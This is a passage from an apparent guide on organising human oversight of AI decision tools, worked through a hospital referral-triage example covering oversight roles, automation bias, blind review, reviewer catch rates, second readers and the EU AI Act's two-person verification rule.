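Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework helps to identify the jobs that oversight requires. It separates working with an AI system from overseeing it, and divides oversight into four parts: task, technology, personnel and organisation. For the hospital, the task is to find urgent patients whom the tool has labelled routine. The technology includes the screen that shows the letters and the log that records overrides. The personnel are the specialists and whoever studies the results. The organisation consists of the rota, the reporting lines and the rules for raising a problem. Filling in all four parts exposes gaps, such as reviewers whom the hospital has named but given no time to review.

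Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Members of their own team with expertise in each field completed it. The exercise showed that experts can use the template and revealed some problems, but it is not evidence that an organisation using it catches more errors.

The first reviewer, the second reviewer and the appeal decider deal with single cases. Three more roles deal with the system as a whole:

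- The technical monitor studies results across many cases, looking for patterns such as a family doctor's practice whose patients the tool keeps missing.
- The system owner answers for the system day to day and can suspend it.
- A committee approves each system and each new use of it, sets conditions, and retires systems that no longer deserve their place.

### Which roles to keep apart

Gaube and colleagues stress that one person can hold several of these roles. Some combinations are dangerous, however, and Laux offers a useful way to think about which ones.

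Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux proposes six principles for building the same "institutionalised distrust" into the oversight of AI. Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence that it works, rotate auditors, make some decisions in groups, limit each body's powers, let people challenge decisions, and publish how the oversight operates. Laux developed these principles mainly for public bodies and has not tested them as a package. They can also conflict, since auditors who rotate every two years, for example, have less time to become good at the job.

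Applied to the six roles, this distrust leads to five rules.

- For any one case, the first reviewer, the second reviewer and the appeal decider are different people, because someone who has already judged a case has a view to defend. They can swap roles on other cases.
- The system owner does not decide appeals. The owner may well have argued for buying the tool, and every successful appeal counts against that choice.
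- The technical monitor is neither the system owner nor a regular reviewer, since the monitor's figures show how well both are doing.
- The system owner can give evidence to the committee but does not vote on their own system.
- The provider's staff hold none of the six roles, though they can supply the monitor with data.

It is less clear whether the person who makes decisions with the tool should also oversee it. Sterz and colleagues see a possible conflict of roles. They imagine an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's scores. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Gaube and colleagues, however, accept a radiologist both using a diagnostic tool and correcting its mistakes. Both views can be right, because the radiologist wants an accurate diagnosis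 in either role, while the HR manager's two roles have different goals. The specialists who read referral letters are more like the radiologist, as long as nobody also asks them to keep the number of urgent appointments down.

### A role chart for the referral tool

Suppose the hospital has adopted the safer arrangement, in which specialists decide every patient's priority and the tool only sets the order in which they read the letters. Letters labelled routine may then wait up to two working days to be read. The chart might look like this.

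| Role | Holder | Powers | Cover for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Associate medical director for outpatients | Suspends and restarts the tool, changes how staff use it, sets the reading rota | Another associate medical director, with the same powers |
| First reviewer | Specialist on the day's reading rota | Sets any priority without approval, can ask for the tool to be stopped | A named standby specialist in the same field |
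| Second reviewer | Another specialist in the same field | Reads the full letter and can change the priority | Next specialist on the rota |
| Appeal decider | Senior specialist who has not handled the case and answers to the medical director for appeals | Changes the priority and books an earlier appointment | A specialist at a neighbouring hospital, by agreement |
| Technical monitor | Analyst in the quality department | Sees all labels and overrides, pauses the tool, reports directly to the committee | A second analyst with the same training and access |
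| Committee | Medical director (chair), a specialist, a family doctor, the head of bookings and a patient representative | Approves uses, sets conditions, retires the tool | At least three members must attend |
| Out-of-hours stop | Manager on call | Stops the tool but cannot restart it | The senior doctor on call |

The chart names a second reviewer so that someone is ready for any case that needs a second review. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements. In this example, if the reviewers disagree, the patient could get the earlier appointment until a third specialist has looked at the letter.

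The committee has a minimum of three members because Laux also argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgments. Larger groups don't guarantee accuracy, since members can reinforce each other's mistakes.

Anyone covering for an absent reviewer needs the same skills as well as the same rank. If only one specialist can recognise a certain kind of mistake and that person is away in August, a general standby can't replace them. The hospital would have to train someone else beforehand or send the letters that need this check to the neighbouring hospital for the month.

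The last row matters if, for example, the provider updates the software on a Friday night and the tool then labels every letter routine. On Saturday the specialist on duty notices that no urgent letters have come in and phones the manager on call. If the manager has to find the system owner first, letters from urgent patients could wait until Tuesday. A manager who can stop the tool can have staff pass on the letters in order of arrival, so the specialist can start reading them that day.

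The manager doesn't need proof that the tool is broken to stop it. A false alarm means some extra reading, while a real fault left running could delay patients' care by days. Only the system owner should restart the tool, after the technical monitor has checked a batch of new labels. The owner also decides whether the hospital must notify the provider and the authorities. EDPS calls the power to stop a system "stop-the-line" authority, and says that people must be able to use it without risk of reprisal. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, senior staff and safety teams decide whether to suspend the tool, which is sensible on a weekday but slow on a Saturday night unless someone on duty can act for them.

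### Choosing who fills the roles

The professional already handling a case usually makes the best first reviewer where the decision depends on knowledge of the subject. A medical specialist can see what a letter about a patient leaves out, and one who also runs clinics finds out what happened to the patients. But professionals have other work, and the EDPS recommends that people do nothing else while overseeing a system. That is hard for a doctor between appointments or a teacher at the end of the day.

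A dedicated team has protected time and sees enough errors to recognise patterns. It makes more sense for large numbers of similar decisions, such as an insurer's routine claims, but the work can become boring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links effective oversight to work that people find stimulating and meaningful and that leaves them some autonomy. This finding is based on workshops and theories of job design, so the remedy is plausible rather than proven. Rotating staff between tasks, which EDPS also recommends, is an easy first step.

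A central committee can apply the same standards everywhere and notice when two departments are about to buy the same unreliable product. Local owners know how staff really use a system and can act the same day, but their reputations often depend on its success. An organisation of any size needs both. The owner should be able to suspend a system at once, and the committee should decide whether to adopt it and whether to keep it.

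An oversight committee is of little use if it cannot change how an AI system is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

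In-house staff know the organisation and can easily ask colleagues questions. Contractors can cover nights, rare specialisms and peaks in work, but their incentives are the main worry. Laux points out that auditors who want repeat business may feel they have to please the client, and a firm paid per case gains from reading quickly. Working conditions are another concern. Large technology companies often use subcontractors to check content that software has flagged, and EDPS describes moderators who have seconds to judge distressing material, often without counselling. A deployer that uses contractors should pay them for their time, not per case, and give them the same files and power to override as its own staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the GDPR, legal accountability stays with the organisation responsible for the data, whoever does the checking.

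### What a small school can do

A school with twelve teachers can't find a different person for every role, and it doesn't need a committee that meets monthly. The head can be the system owner and the class teacher the first reviewer, with a colleague as second reviewer when a case needs one. The office manager can be the technical monitor by counting, once a term, how often teachers changed the tool's marks and for which pupils. Several schools could share a committee.

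A small school most needs outside help with appeals, because everyone on the staff works for the head. Two neighbouring schools could decide each other's appeals at almost no cost. If the school has to compromise, it should combine other roles before it lets anyone rule on a complaint about their own decision.

A school can also reduce the oversight it needs. The EDPS accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter arrangements, so a school might keep using a tool to comment on practice essays but stop using its marks. Some legal duties may remain even then. For small teams, Sharma suggests first listing the systems, then recording why each is or isn't high-risk, naming overseers for the riskiest uses, and finally testing whether monitoring and escalation work. If the head is away and nobody can cover, the school can switch the tool off and let teachers mark by hand.

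### The moral crumple zone

Naming the people responsible for oversight carries a risk, because it makes clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can take the blame for its failure even though they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

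One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when the reactor was losing its coolant. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. The operators did make mistakes, but early headlines blamed the accident on human error and gave much less attention to the design of the control room.

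After an Air France jet crashed in 2009, American news reports likewise focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and had begun replacing them, but the sensors on this jet had not yet been replaced. A deployer should therefore ask its provider for a list of known faults and make sure reviewers see it.

Elish studied famous accidents and how the American press covered them, but the same thing could easily happen in smaller cases that seldom make the news, such as a late hospital appointment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* imagines a lender whose reviewer checks 300 proposals from an AI agent each day and approves some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. It treats those approvals as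 evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly.

Giving a reviewer fewer choices may not shift blame to the AI or its developer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants oversee a system that allowed them six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants held the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

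One of Elish's counterexamples suggests a partial remedy, which is for an organisation to find out what went wrong before it asks who was at fault. EDPS also recommends this. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

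According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people who answer for a result need room to use their own judgment as well as something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but lack that room. A hospital can check its role chart for this in advance by imagining, for each role, a patient who came to harm and asking whether the person in it could have known about the danger and could have acted.

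The first reviewer is the most exposed to blame. Suppose a specialist gives a patient low priority because the letter left out a symptom. Phoning the practice would have revealed it, but the specialist can fairly be blamed for not phoning only if they had time to do so. If the rota allowed two hours for four hours of reading, the system owner is responsible. Similarly, a second reviewer who sees only a colleague's summary can't fairly be blamed for missing what it leaves out, so under the chart they receive the full letter.

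The appeal decider might agree that a patient is urgent but have no appointment to offer. The power to book one helps little unless the hospital keeps some slots free. The technical monitor can report a dangerous pattern and have the warning ignored, and the report will still show that the monitor knew. It helps if the monitor can pause the tool, and a rule requiring the system owner to answer each warning in writing within a week would help too.

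The system owner is senior enough to accept blame, provided they can suspend the tool in practice. They can't if the finance director has to agree or if the year's budget depends on the tool running. The manager on call can suspend the tool but knows the least about the system, so they need a short written list of warning signs and a promise that nobody will penalise them for a false alarm.

The committee, by contrast, has plenty of power, but its members share the blame so widely that none of them may feel responsible. The hospital should record how each member voted and why, so that a decision to keep a faulty tool can be traced to the people who supported it.

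## Making the first reviewer's check effective

A diligent specialist with the skill, authority and protected hours the role requires can still approve almost everything the tool produces. This happens when reviewers trust the output too readily, have to rush, see only the information the system used, or find it easier to agree than to disagree. A deployer can reduce each of these problems, though most of the remedies take extra time.

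### How a check becomes a rubber stamp

Automation bias can lead people to ignore what they know or can see for themselves. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cites a British study in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition three times more often than was justified. The authority suggests paying attention to how people in an organisation talk about an algorithm, because staff who keep hearing how reliable it is will find it harder to contradict its output.

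The order of information also matters because people judge what they see later against what they saw first, an effect known as anchoring. A specialist who sees "routine" at the top of the screen may well read the letter looking for signs that it is routine. The Dutch draft cites work by Green and Chen (2021), who found that reviewers were more likely to call something a risk when they could see an algorithm's risk score.

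Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to avoid deferring to the AI's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of mistake they expected the system to make. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they can't show which approach catches more errors.

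A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack information. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer who knows that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day will see the mistake at once, but one who has only the clocking-in data will probably agree with the algorithm.

Even a reviewer who spots an error may not know how to correct it. The authority describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. But nobody has shown the manager how to change anything in the system, so the alert stands.

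These problems can easily occur together. In an ICO case study of recruitment, a manager trained to review every candidate's score still only glances at the lowest-rated candidates before rejecting them. Most employers the regulator spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it was making them.

### What the Dutch and UK regulators expect

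The Dutch authority's final guidance, published on 23 July 2025, covers reviewers, technology, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, use screens that counter automation bias, and have manageable workloads and real authority to override the algorithm. Organisations should also monitor how often reviewers override it.

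The UK's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets out similar criteria. It also asks organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO adds that profiling needs particular care because it is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

The UK guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator will withdraw its older guidance only when the new version is ready, and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).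 UK deployers can reasonably design their reviews around the draft now, because the older guidance also required human involvement to be more than a token gesture.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK's specific safeguards for automated decisions don't apply where human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation therefore has an incentive to describe a weak check as meaningful. If nobody challenges that description, the affected person gets neither a proper review nor the safeguards that should apply without one.

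### Can reviewers tell good advice from bad?

A useful reviewer overrides wrong outputs much more often than correct ones, so frequent overrides alone don't show that a reviewer is helping. A deployer needs to know what share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides (the catch rate) and what share of correct ones.

In a Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending, HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed unfair AI recommendations as readily as fair ones (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

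This kind of review does not filter out bad advice. If a specialist at the hospital changed 2% of the routine labels regardless of whether they were right, the specialist would find 4 of the 200 missed urgent patients and wrongly upgrade 342 others.

The study doesn't show that every review is this poor. Discrimination is often visible only across many decisions, since each rejected candidate may have some plausible weakness. By contrast, a specialist can notice a dangerous symptom in a single referral letter. So the hospital could reasonably hope to do better than the recruiters and lenders, but it would have to measure its own reviewers to find out.

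### One reviewer and 17,300 letters

Suppose the hospital lets the tool's labels stand unless someone changes them, and asks one specialist to read every letter labelled routine. The specialist spends two minutes on each letter, when a full reading takes three, for a total of 577 hours a year. This reviewer catches 60% of the 200 errors and wrongly upgrades 2% of the 17,100 correct labels. The last column shows the results if the same reviewer catches only 30% of the errors.

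| | No review | 60% catch rate | 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients found | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Urgent patients still missed | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| Routine patients wrongly upgraded | 0 | 342 | 342 |
| Labels changed | 0 | 462 (2.7%) | 402 (2.3%) |
| Share of changes that were right | – | 26% | 15% |
| Hours of reading per urgent patient found | – | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Even the better reviewer leaves 80 urgent patients in the ordinary queue, and about three in four of that reviewer's upgrades are mistakes. The upgrades add 462 referrals to the 2,700 that the tool labels urgent. If the hospital has no early appointments to spare, it will need 17% more of them or all its urgent patients will wait longer.

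If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, another 60 urgent patients would go unnoticed each year. The hospital might not realise, because the reviewer would spend the same hours and change almost as many labels. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an output as a starting point for further investigation, but here the rejection rate would fall only from 2.7% to 2.3%, which could easily pass for normal variation. To measure the catch rate, the hospital needs cases whose right answer it already knows.

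### Judging the case before seeing the output

The most direct remedy for anchoring is blind review, in which reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's output. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related point in September 2026. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

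The Dutch draft proposes having reviewers decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing the two sets of answers. It calls this "cognitive forcing", since reviewers have to think the case through for themselves. The exercise is meant to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgment. The draft gives no figure for how much it improves accuracy.

At the hospital, the screen could hide the tool's label until the specialist has entered a priority. This won't work if the specialist receives only letters labelled routine, because they will already know the label, so the hospital would have to mix all 20,000 letters together. At two minutes per letter, that would add only 90 hours of reading. It would also give the specialist more reason to stay alert, because one letter in ten would concern a truly urgent patient, compared with one in 87 before. Once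 the specialist had entered a priority, the screen would show the tool's label, and the specialist would look at the letter again if the two differed.

Specialists would have to read the mixed letters on the day they arrive, or urgent patients would wait behind routine ones. If the hospital can't manage that, it can keep using the labels to set the reading order but add some letters labelled routine to the first batch, so that specialists can't assume every letter in it is urgent. The Dutch authority similarly recommends that systems that select people for further checks also include some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select.

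Blind review uses up most of the time that an AI tool might save. It makes sense for decisions at levels 3 and 4 of the grading procedure, where a person has to consider every case anyway. For level 2 decisions, it may be enough to hide the output in a sample of cases and see whether reviewers reach different conclusions without it.

Showing reviewers the output with an explanation and trusting them to assess it can backfire. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* notes that an explanation doesn't necessarily help people notice when a system is unsuited to a case, and may even make them rely on it too much. Reviewers who have already formed a view are better placed to use an explanation, because they have something to compare it with.

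Where a reviewer has to see the output first, its appearance can still affect their judgement. The Dutch authority warns that a red risk score in a fraud system can suggest guilt, and that a number such as 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. If a list sorts people alphabetically by town, those from Amsterdam may face more investigations than those from Zoetermeer because reviewers reach them first.

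### Giving reviewers facts the system lacks

Reviewers are most likely to improve on a system when they have information it lacks. In the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, but a person sees that someone has misplaced a comma. An algorithm may also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. To catch such errors, reviewers need permission to look into oddities and correct the data.

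The hospital's specialists should therefore have the patient's earlier records on the same screen as the letter, and a direct phone number for each practice. Suppose the practice that writes two-line letters sends 300 referrals a year that the tool labels routine, and 40 of them are actually urgent. Phoning about all 300 would take 25 hours at five minutes a call. If the calls identified only half of the 40, specialists would spend 75 minutes for each urgent patient found, whereas reading the whole routine pile takes 4.8 hours for each one.

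A screen with hundreds of data points can overwhelm a reviewer, and some personal details should not affect the decision. Asking the affected person for more information can also do harm. A benefits claimant who gets an unexpected request for bank statements may reasonably fear being accused of fraud. The Dutch authority recommends training reviewers to recognise when an enquiry would help and whether they could find the information another way.

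### Setting a time budget per case

The Dutch authority doubts that a fixed review time would suit every decision. It advises organisations to measure how long reviewers need during the testing stage, before the system is used for real decisions.

The hospital could ask several specialists to read 50 old letters at their own pace, phoning practices where necessary. Multiplying the time they take per letter by the expected number of letters gives the hours the rota must provide. Using the slower readers' times is safer, because allowing only the average time would rush about half the team. If the rota can't provide enough hours, the hospital should send fewer letters through the tool or change what it uses the labels for, rather than hide the shortage by allowing less time per letter.

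Extra reading time has diminishing returns. Reading the routine letters for three minutes each instead of two would take another 288 hours. If that found 30 of the 80 patients still missed, it would take 9.6 hours to find each one. The phone calls would take far less time per patient found, so the hospital should put staff time into those first.

Even with a sensible budget, a daily target could lead to hurried approvals like those in Robodebt. Managers can instead watch for a growing backlog and treat it as evidence that the rota has too few reviewers.

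### Making agreement take as much effort as an override

The Dutch authority expects training to prepare reviewers to justify both accepting and rejecting an output. This supports asking the hospital's specialists for a brief reason whether they accept or reject it.

The form should have a field for the fact that decided the case. Writing "pain for two years, normal scan in May" instead of just "agree with tool" shows that the specialist read the letter. A drop-down menu of reasons is quicker, but the specialist could soon start choosing the top item every time. Typing a few words might take 15 seconds per case, which adds up to 72 hours a year across the routine pile, and the organisation has to budget for that time.

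These notes also give a UK organisation the record of human involvement that the draft guidance calls for. At the hospital, the technical monitor can search them for signs that the check is failing, such as one reviewer giving the same reason 60 times in a morning.

If the screen offers only "urgent" and "routine", a specialist who can't tell from a vague letter which is right will probably leave the label unchanged. A third button lets them say they're unsure and ask the practice for more information.

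Reviewers also need to trust that the reasons they record won't be used against them. In Poland's job centres, a trainer warned advisers not to correct the algorithm's profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers seldom made corrections. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that organisations assess the quality of reviews without punishing individual mistakes, and acknowledges that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm. The hospital could have the technical monitor read the specialists' notes for patterns, and keep the notes out of their annual appraisals.

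### Rotation and variety

Over 250 working days, the routine pile averages about 69 letters a day, with fewer than one missed urgent patient a day among them. A specialist could go several days in a row in which approving every letter would have been right, which makes it hard to keep looking carefully.

If four specialists shared the work, each would read for about 35 minutes a day, which is easier to do well than one session of more than two hours. However, each would come across only about 50 of the tool's errors a year, and so would learn its weaknesses more slowly. A short monthly meeting to discuss the errors they have found would help make up for this.

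The Dutch authority also suggests building control questions into the screen, varying how it presents results, and regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm. To vary the presentation, a fraud system could describe a specific risk of theft or vandalism instead of giving a general score. The authority warns that a different presentation can lead to a different decision, so the organisation must make sure it still treats people equally. For the hospital, varying the order of the letters within a day's batch would be safer than showing the same information in different ways.

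### When the system is better than the reviewer

Human review can make a system less accurate. The hospital's tool labels 94.5% of referrals correctly. The reviewer with the 60% catch rate corrects 120 wrong labels but wrongly upgrades 342 correct ones, so accuracy falls to 93.4%. To reduce total errors, this reviewer would have to wrongly upgrade fewer than 0.7% of the correct labels.

The hospital may still want the review, because the two errors do different amounts of harm. The reviewer makes almost three unnecessary upgrades for every urgent patient found. That is worthwhile if delaying an urgent patient by months is at least three times as bad as giving an early appointment to someone who could have waited, and most people would think it much worse. With the 30% catch rate, the reviewer makes nearly six unnecessary upgrades for every urgent patient found, which may still be worthwhile,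 but only if the hospital has enough appointments.

Where both errors are equally harmful, there is no such compensation. A teacher who changes more right marks than wrong ones makes the marking worse, however conscientious they are. Reviewers also have biases, and the Dutch authority accepts that removing these may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm. It also warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system even when they know it is more accurate than they are. Training that covers only automation bias could push staff towards this opposite mistake.

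Review can also become less worthwhile as the tool improves. Suppose an update cuts the tool's missed urgent referrals from 200 to 50 and the reviewer stays the same. The reviewer now finds 30 patients a year, spending 19 hours for each one found, and still wrongly upgrades 342 others. The review was clearly worthwhile before the update but is now hard to defend, so the hospital should repeat the calculation after every major update.

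The hospital could help by encouraging specialists to override the tool when they have a fact it lacked or can point to something it misread, and to take a second look when they only weigh the same facts differently. This should remain advice, because forbidding every other kind of override would remove the discretion that the ICO expects in meaningful human involvement.

If the reviewer still does more harm than good, the deployer shouldn't keep the review for appearances. The ICO gives employers a choice between involving a human meaningfully in every decision and openly automating decisions with the legal safeguards. A UK deployer whose reviewers make the system's accurate decisions worse could choose automation if the restrictions on sensitive data allow it. In the EU, a deployer would first need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

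### Does oversight excuse flawed tools?

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the work on risk scores, argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. Officials accept a system they would otherwise reject because someone will check its output, even though there may be little evidence that this person can find errors. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens refers to a 2024 discussion in which Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, raised a concern similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. They argued that human intervention is only a "band-aid" on a broken process if the design is bad or the organisation should never have used an algorithm at all.

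The hospital's committee could easily make this mistake. It might approve the tool assuming that a specialist will catch most of the 200 patients the tool misses. If the specialist actually catches only 30% of them, the committee has unknowingly accepted 140 missed patients a year.

Green's argument is strongest when an organisation is deciding whether to adopt a system. It is a weaker reason to remove reviewers from a system already in use, because even the poor reviewer finds 60 urgent patients whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. Specialists reading every letter without the tool would also miss some urgent patients, and a hospital that has never counted those misses can't tell whether the tool is better or worse.

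The committee should therefore ask for the catch rate before it approves the tool. This rate should be measured on old letters, with the same screen and the same two minutes that reviewers will have in practice. The committee should also decide how many missed patients it would accept if the reviewer caught none. If that number is far below 200, the hospital should not let the tool's labels decide how long patients wait.

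## Deciding when a second reviewer is worth having

The specialist who reads the hospital's 17,300 routine letters and finds 60% of the tool's errors still leaves 80 urgent patients in the ordinary queue. A second specialist reading the same letters would double the reading time and might find most of those 80 patients or hardly any, depending on why the first missed them.

### Five ways to arrange a second check

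The table gives the hospital's extra reading time at two minutes per letter, assuming the tool's labels stand unless a specialist changes them.

| Form of second check | Extra reading | Rule when reviewers disagree | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind parallel review: two people judge every case without seeing each other's answer | 577 hours | Either can upgrade alone, both must agree, or a third specialist decides | Both miss the same cases, and their agreement looks like proof |
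| Sequential review: the second reviewer sees the first opinion | Up to 577 hours, usually less | The second reviewer or a third specialist decides | The second reviewer copies the first |
| Disagreements only: a second person reads the cases in which the first reviewer overrode the tool | 15 hours for 462 letters | The second reviewer confirms or cancels the override | Nobody rereads the errors that the first reviewer let through |
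| Random sample: a second person rereads, say, 5% of cases | 29 hours for 865 letters | The patient gets the earlier appointment until the two reviewers agree | Managers treat the sample as protection for everyone |
| Least certain cases: a second person reads the 20% of labels the tool is least sure of | 115 hours for 3,460 letters | As for blind parallel review | Errors the tool is confident about get through |

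A second check can fail without anyone noticing if the second reviewer copies the first. In British breast screening, two people read each scan and a third, the arbiter, usually settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some decisions to recall women for more tests. Because the two readers then agreed, those cases could bypass the arbiter, and more healthy women had tests they didn't need.

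Checking only the overrides, which are few and look like the risky decisions, would not find any of the 80 missed patients, because the first reviewer and the tool agree about all of them. It can also do harm. If an equally good specialist had to confirm each of the 462 upgrades, and made mistakes independently of the first reviewer, they would cancel 335 of the 342 wrong upgrades and free those early appointments. But they would also cancel 48 of the 120 right ones, sending those urgent patients back to the ordinary queue.

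A random sample of 865 letters would contain about four of the missed patients, and the second reader would find two or three. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many errors get through in the other letters.

Choosing the least certain cases for second review works only if the tool's errors are concentrated in those cases. The tool may wrongly classify a two-line letter as routine, with high certainty, because the letter leaves out the crucial symptom. The hospital can check for this on old letters before it relies on the tool's certainty.

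### How many more errors a second reader finds

Let *q* be the share of the tool's errors that each reviewer misses, here 0.4. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, both miss *q*², or 16%, of the errors. Usually, though, a letter that misleads one specialist is more likely to mislead another. The correlation *r* measures this, from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same letters. The share that both miss is:

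*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *q* of the errors. The share they both miss is *q*² if their misses are independent, and it can be at most *q*, which is *q*(1 − *q*) higher. The correlation is the actual increase over *q*² divided by this maximum increase.

With *r* = 0, both specialists miss 32 of the 200 urgent patients. With *r* = 0.5, both miss 56 (28%). The next table compares these results with a second reading of only the 3,460 least certain letters, assuming that these include the letters of half the 80 patients still missed. In every row, a second reviewer can upgrade a patient without the first reviewer's agreement.

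| Second reader | Extra hours | Further urgent patients found | Still missed | Hours per further patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 | – |
| All letters, *r* = 0 | 577 | 48 | 32 | 12 |
| All letters, *r* = 0.5 | 577 | 24 | 56 | 24 |
| Least certain 20%, *r* = 0 | 115 | 24 | 56 | 4.8 |
| Least certain 20%, *r* = 0.5 | 115 | 12 | 68 | 9.6 |

The first reviewer spent 4.8 hours on each patient found, so a full second reading takes at least two and a half times as long per patient found. A second reading of only the least certain letters can match the first reviewer's rate because, after the first reading, errors are about as common in that group as they were in the whole pile at the start. Phoning the practice that writes two-line letters takes 75 minutes per patient found, less than any of these readings, so the hospital should do that before it pays for a second reader.

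A second reader also makes mistakes. If the two specialists' wrong upgrades are unrelated, a full second reading raises the number of wrong upgrades from 342 to 677. The hospital would give 335 more early appointments to people who could have waited, about seven for each additional urgent patient the second reading finds when *r* = 0.

The rule for settling disagreements can change the result as much as adding a second reader does. Two independent specialists would disagree about 766 letters, of which 96 concern urgent patients. The hospital could let either specialist upgrade a letter alone, require both to agree, or have a third specialist decide the disputed letters. The figures below assume that the third specialist is as good as the others and makes mistakes independently of them.

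| Rule | Urgent patients found | Wrong upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 342 |
| Either of two can upgrade | 168 | 677 |
| A third specialist settles disagreements | 130 | 20 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 7 |

Having a third specialist decide removes nearly all the wrong upgrades but finds only ten more urgent patients than a single reader. An arbiter who takes more time or has more information may do better. Still, a deployer that wants to find missed cases should normally let either reviewer raise the alarm. Where a false alarm does more harm than a missed case, as when a college accuses a student of cheating, requiring both reviewers to agree makes more sense.

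The hospital can estimate *r* before it hires anyone by having two specialists separately read the same old letters, which include 100 known errors. If each specialist misses 40 errors and 16 of those are the same, *r* is about 0. If 28 are the same, *r* is about 0.5, and the hospital should find out what those 28 letters lack before it pays for more reading.

### The AI Act's one two-person rule

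The AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a camera feed. Under Article 14(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider must build measures for this into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

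Suppose a football club uses face recognition to spot banned fans, in a country where other laws allow it. Two people would have to confirm a match before a steward turned anyone away, and if either doubted it, the steward would let the fan in. Requiring agreement suits this case because a false match harms an innocent person.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats two separate checks as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff.

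The two people can come from one organisation or several, and one of them can be the person operating the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*. The club's camera operator and a supervisor would therefore qualify. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

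A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that both compared the faces. The article does not expressly bar the second person from seeing the first answer, although "separately" suggests that each should make their own comparison. The club should hide the first answer to prevent the copying seen in breast screening. The article's two-person rule will apply from 2 December 2027, along with the other requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems.

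### Two readers for every mammogram

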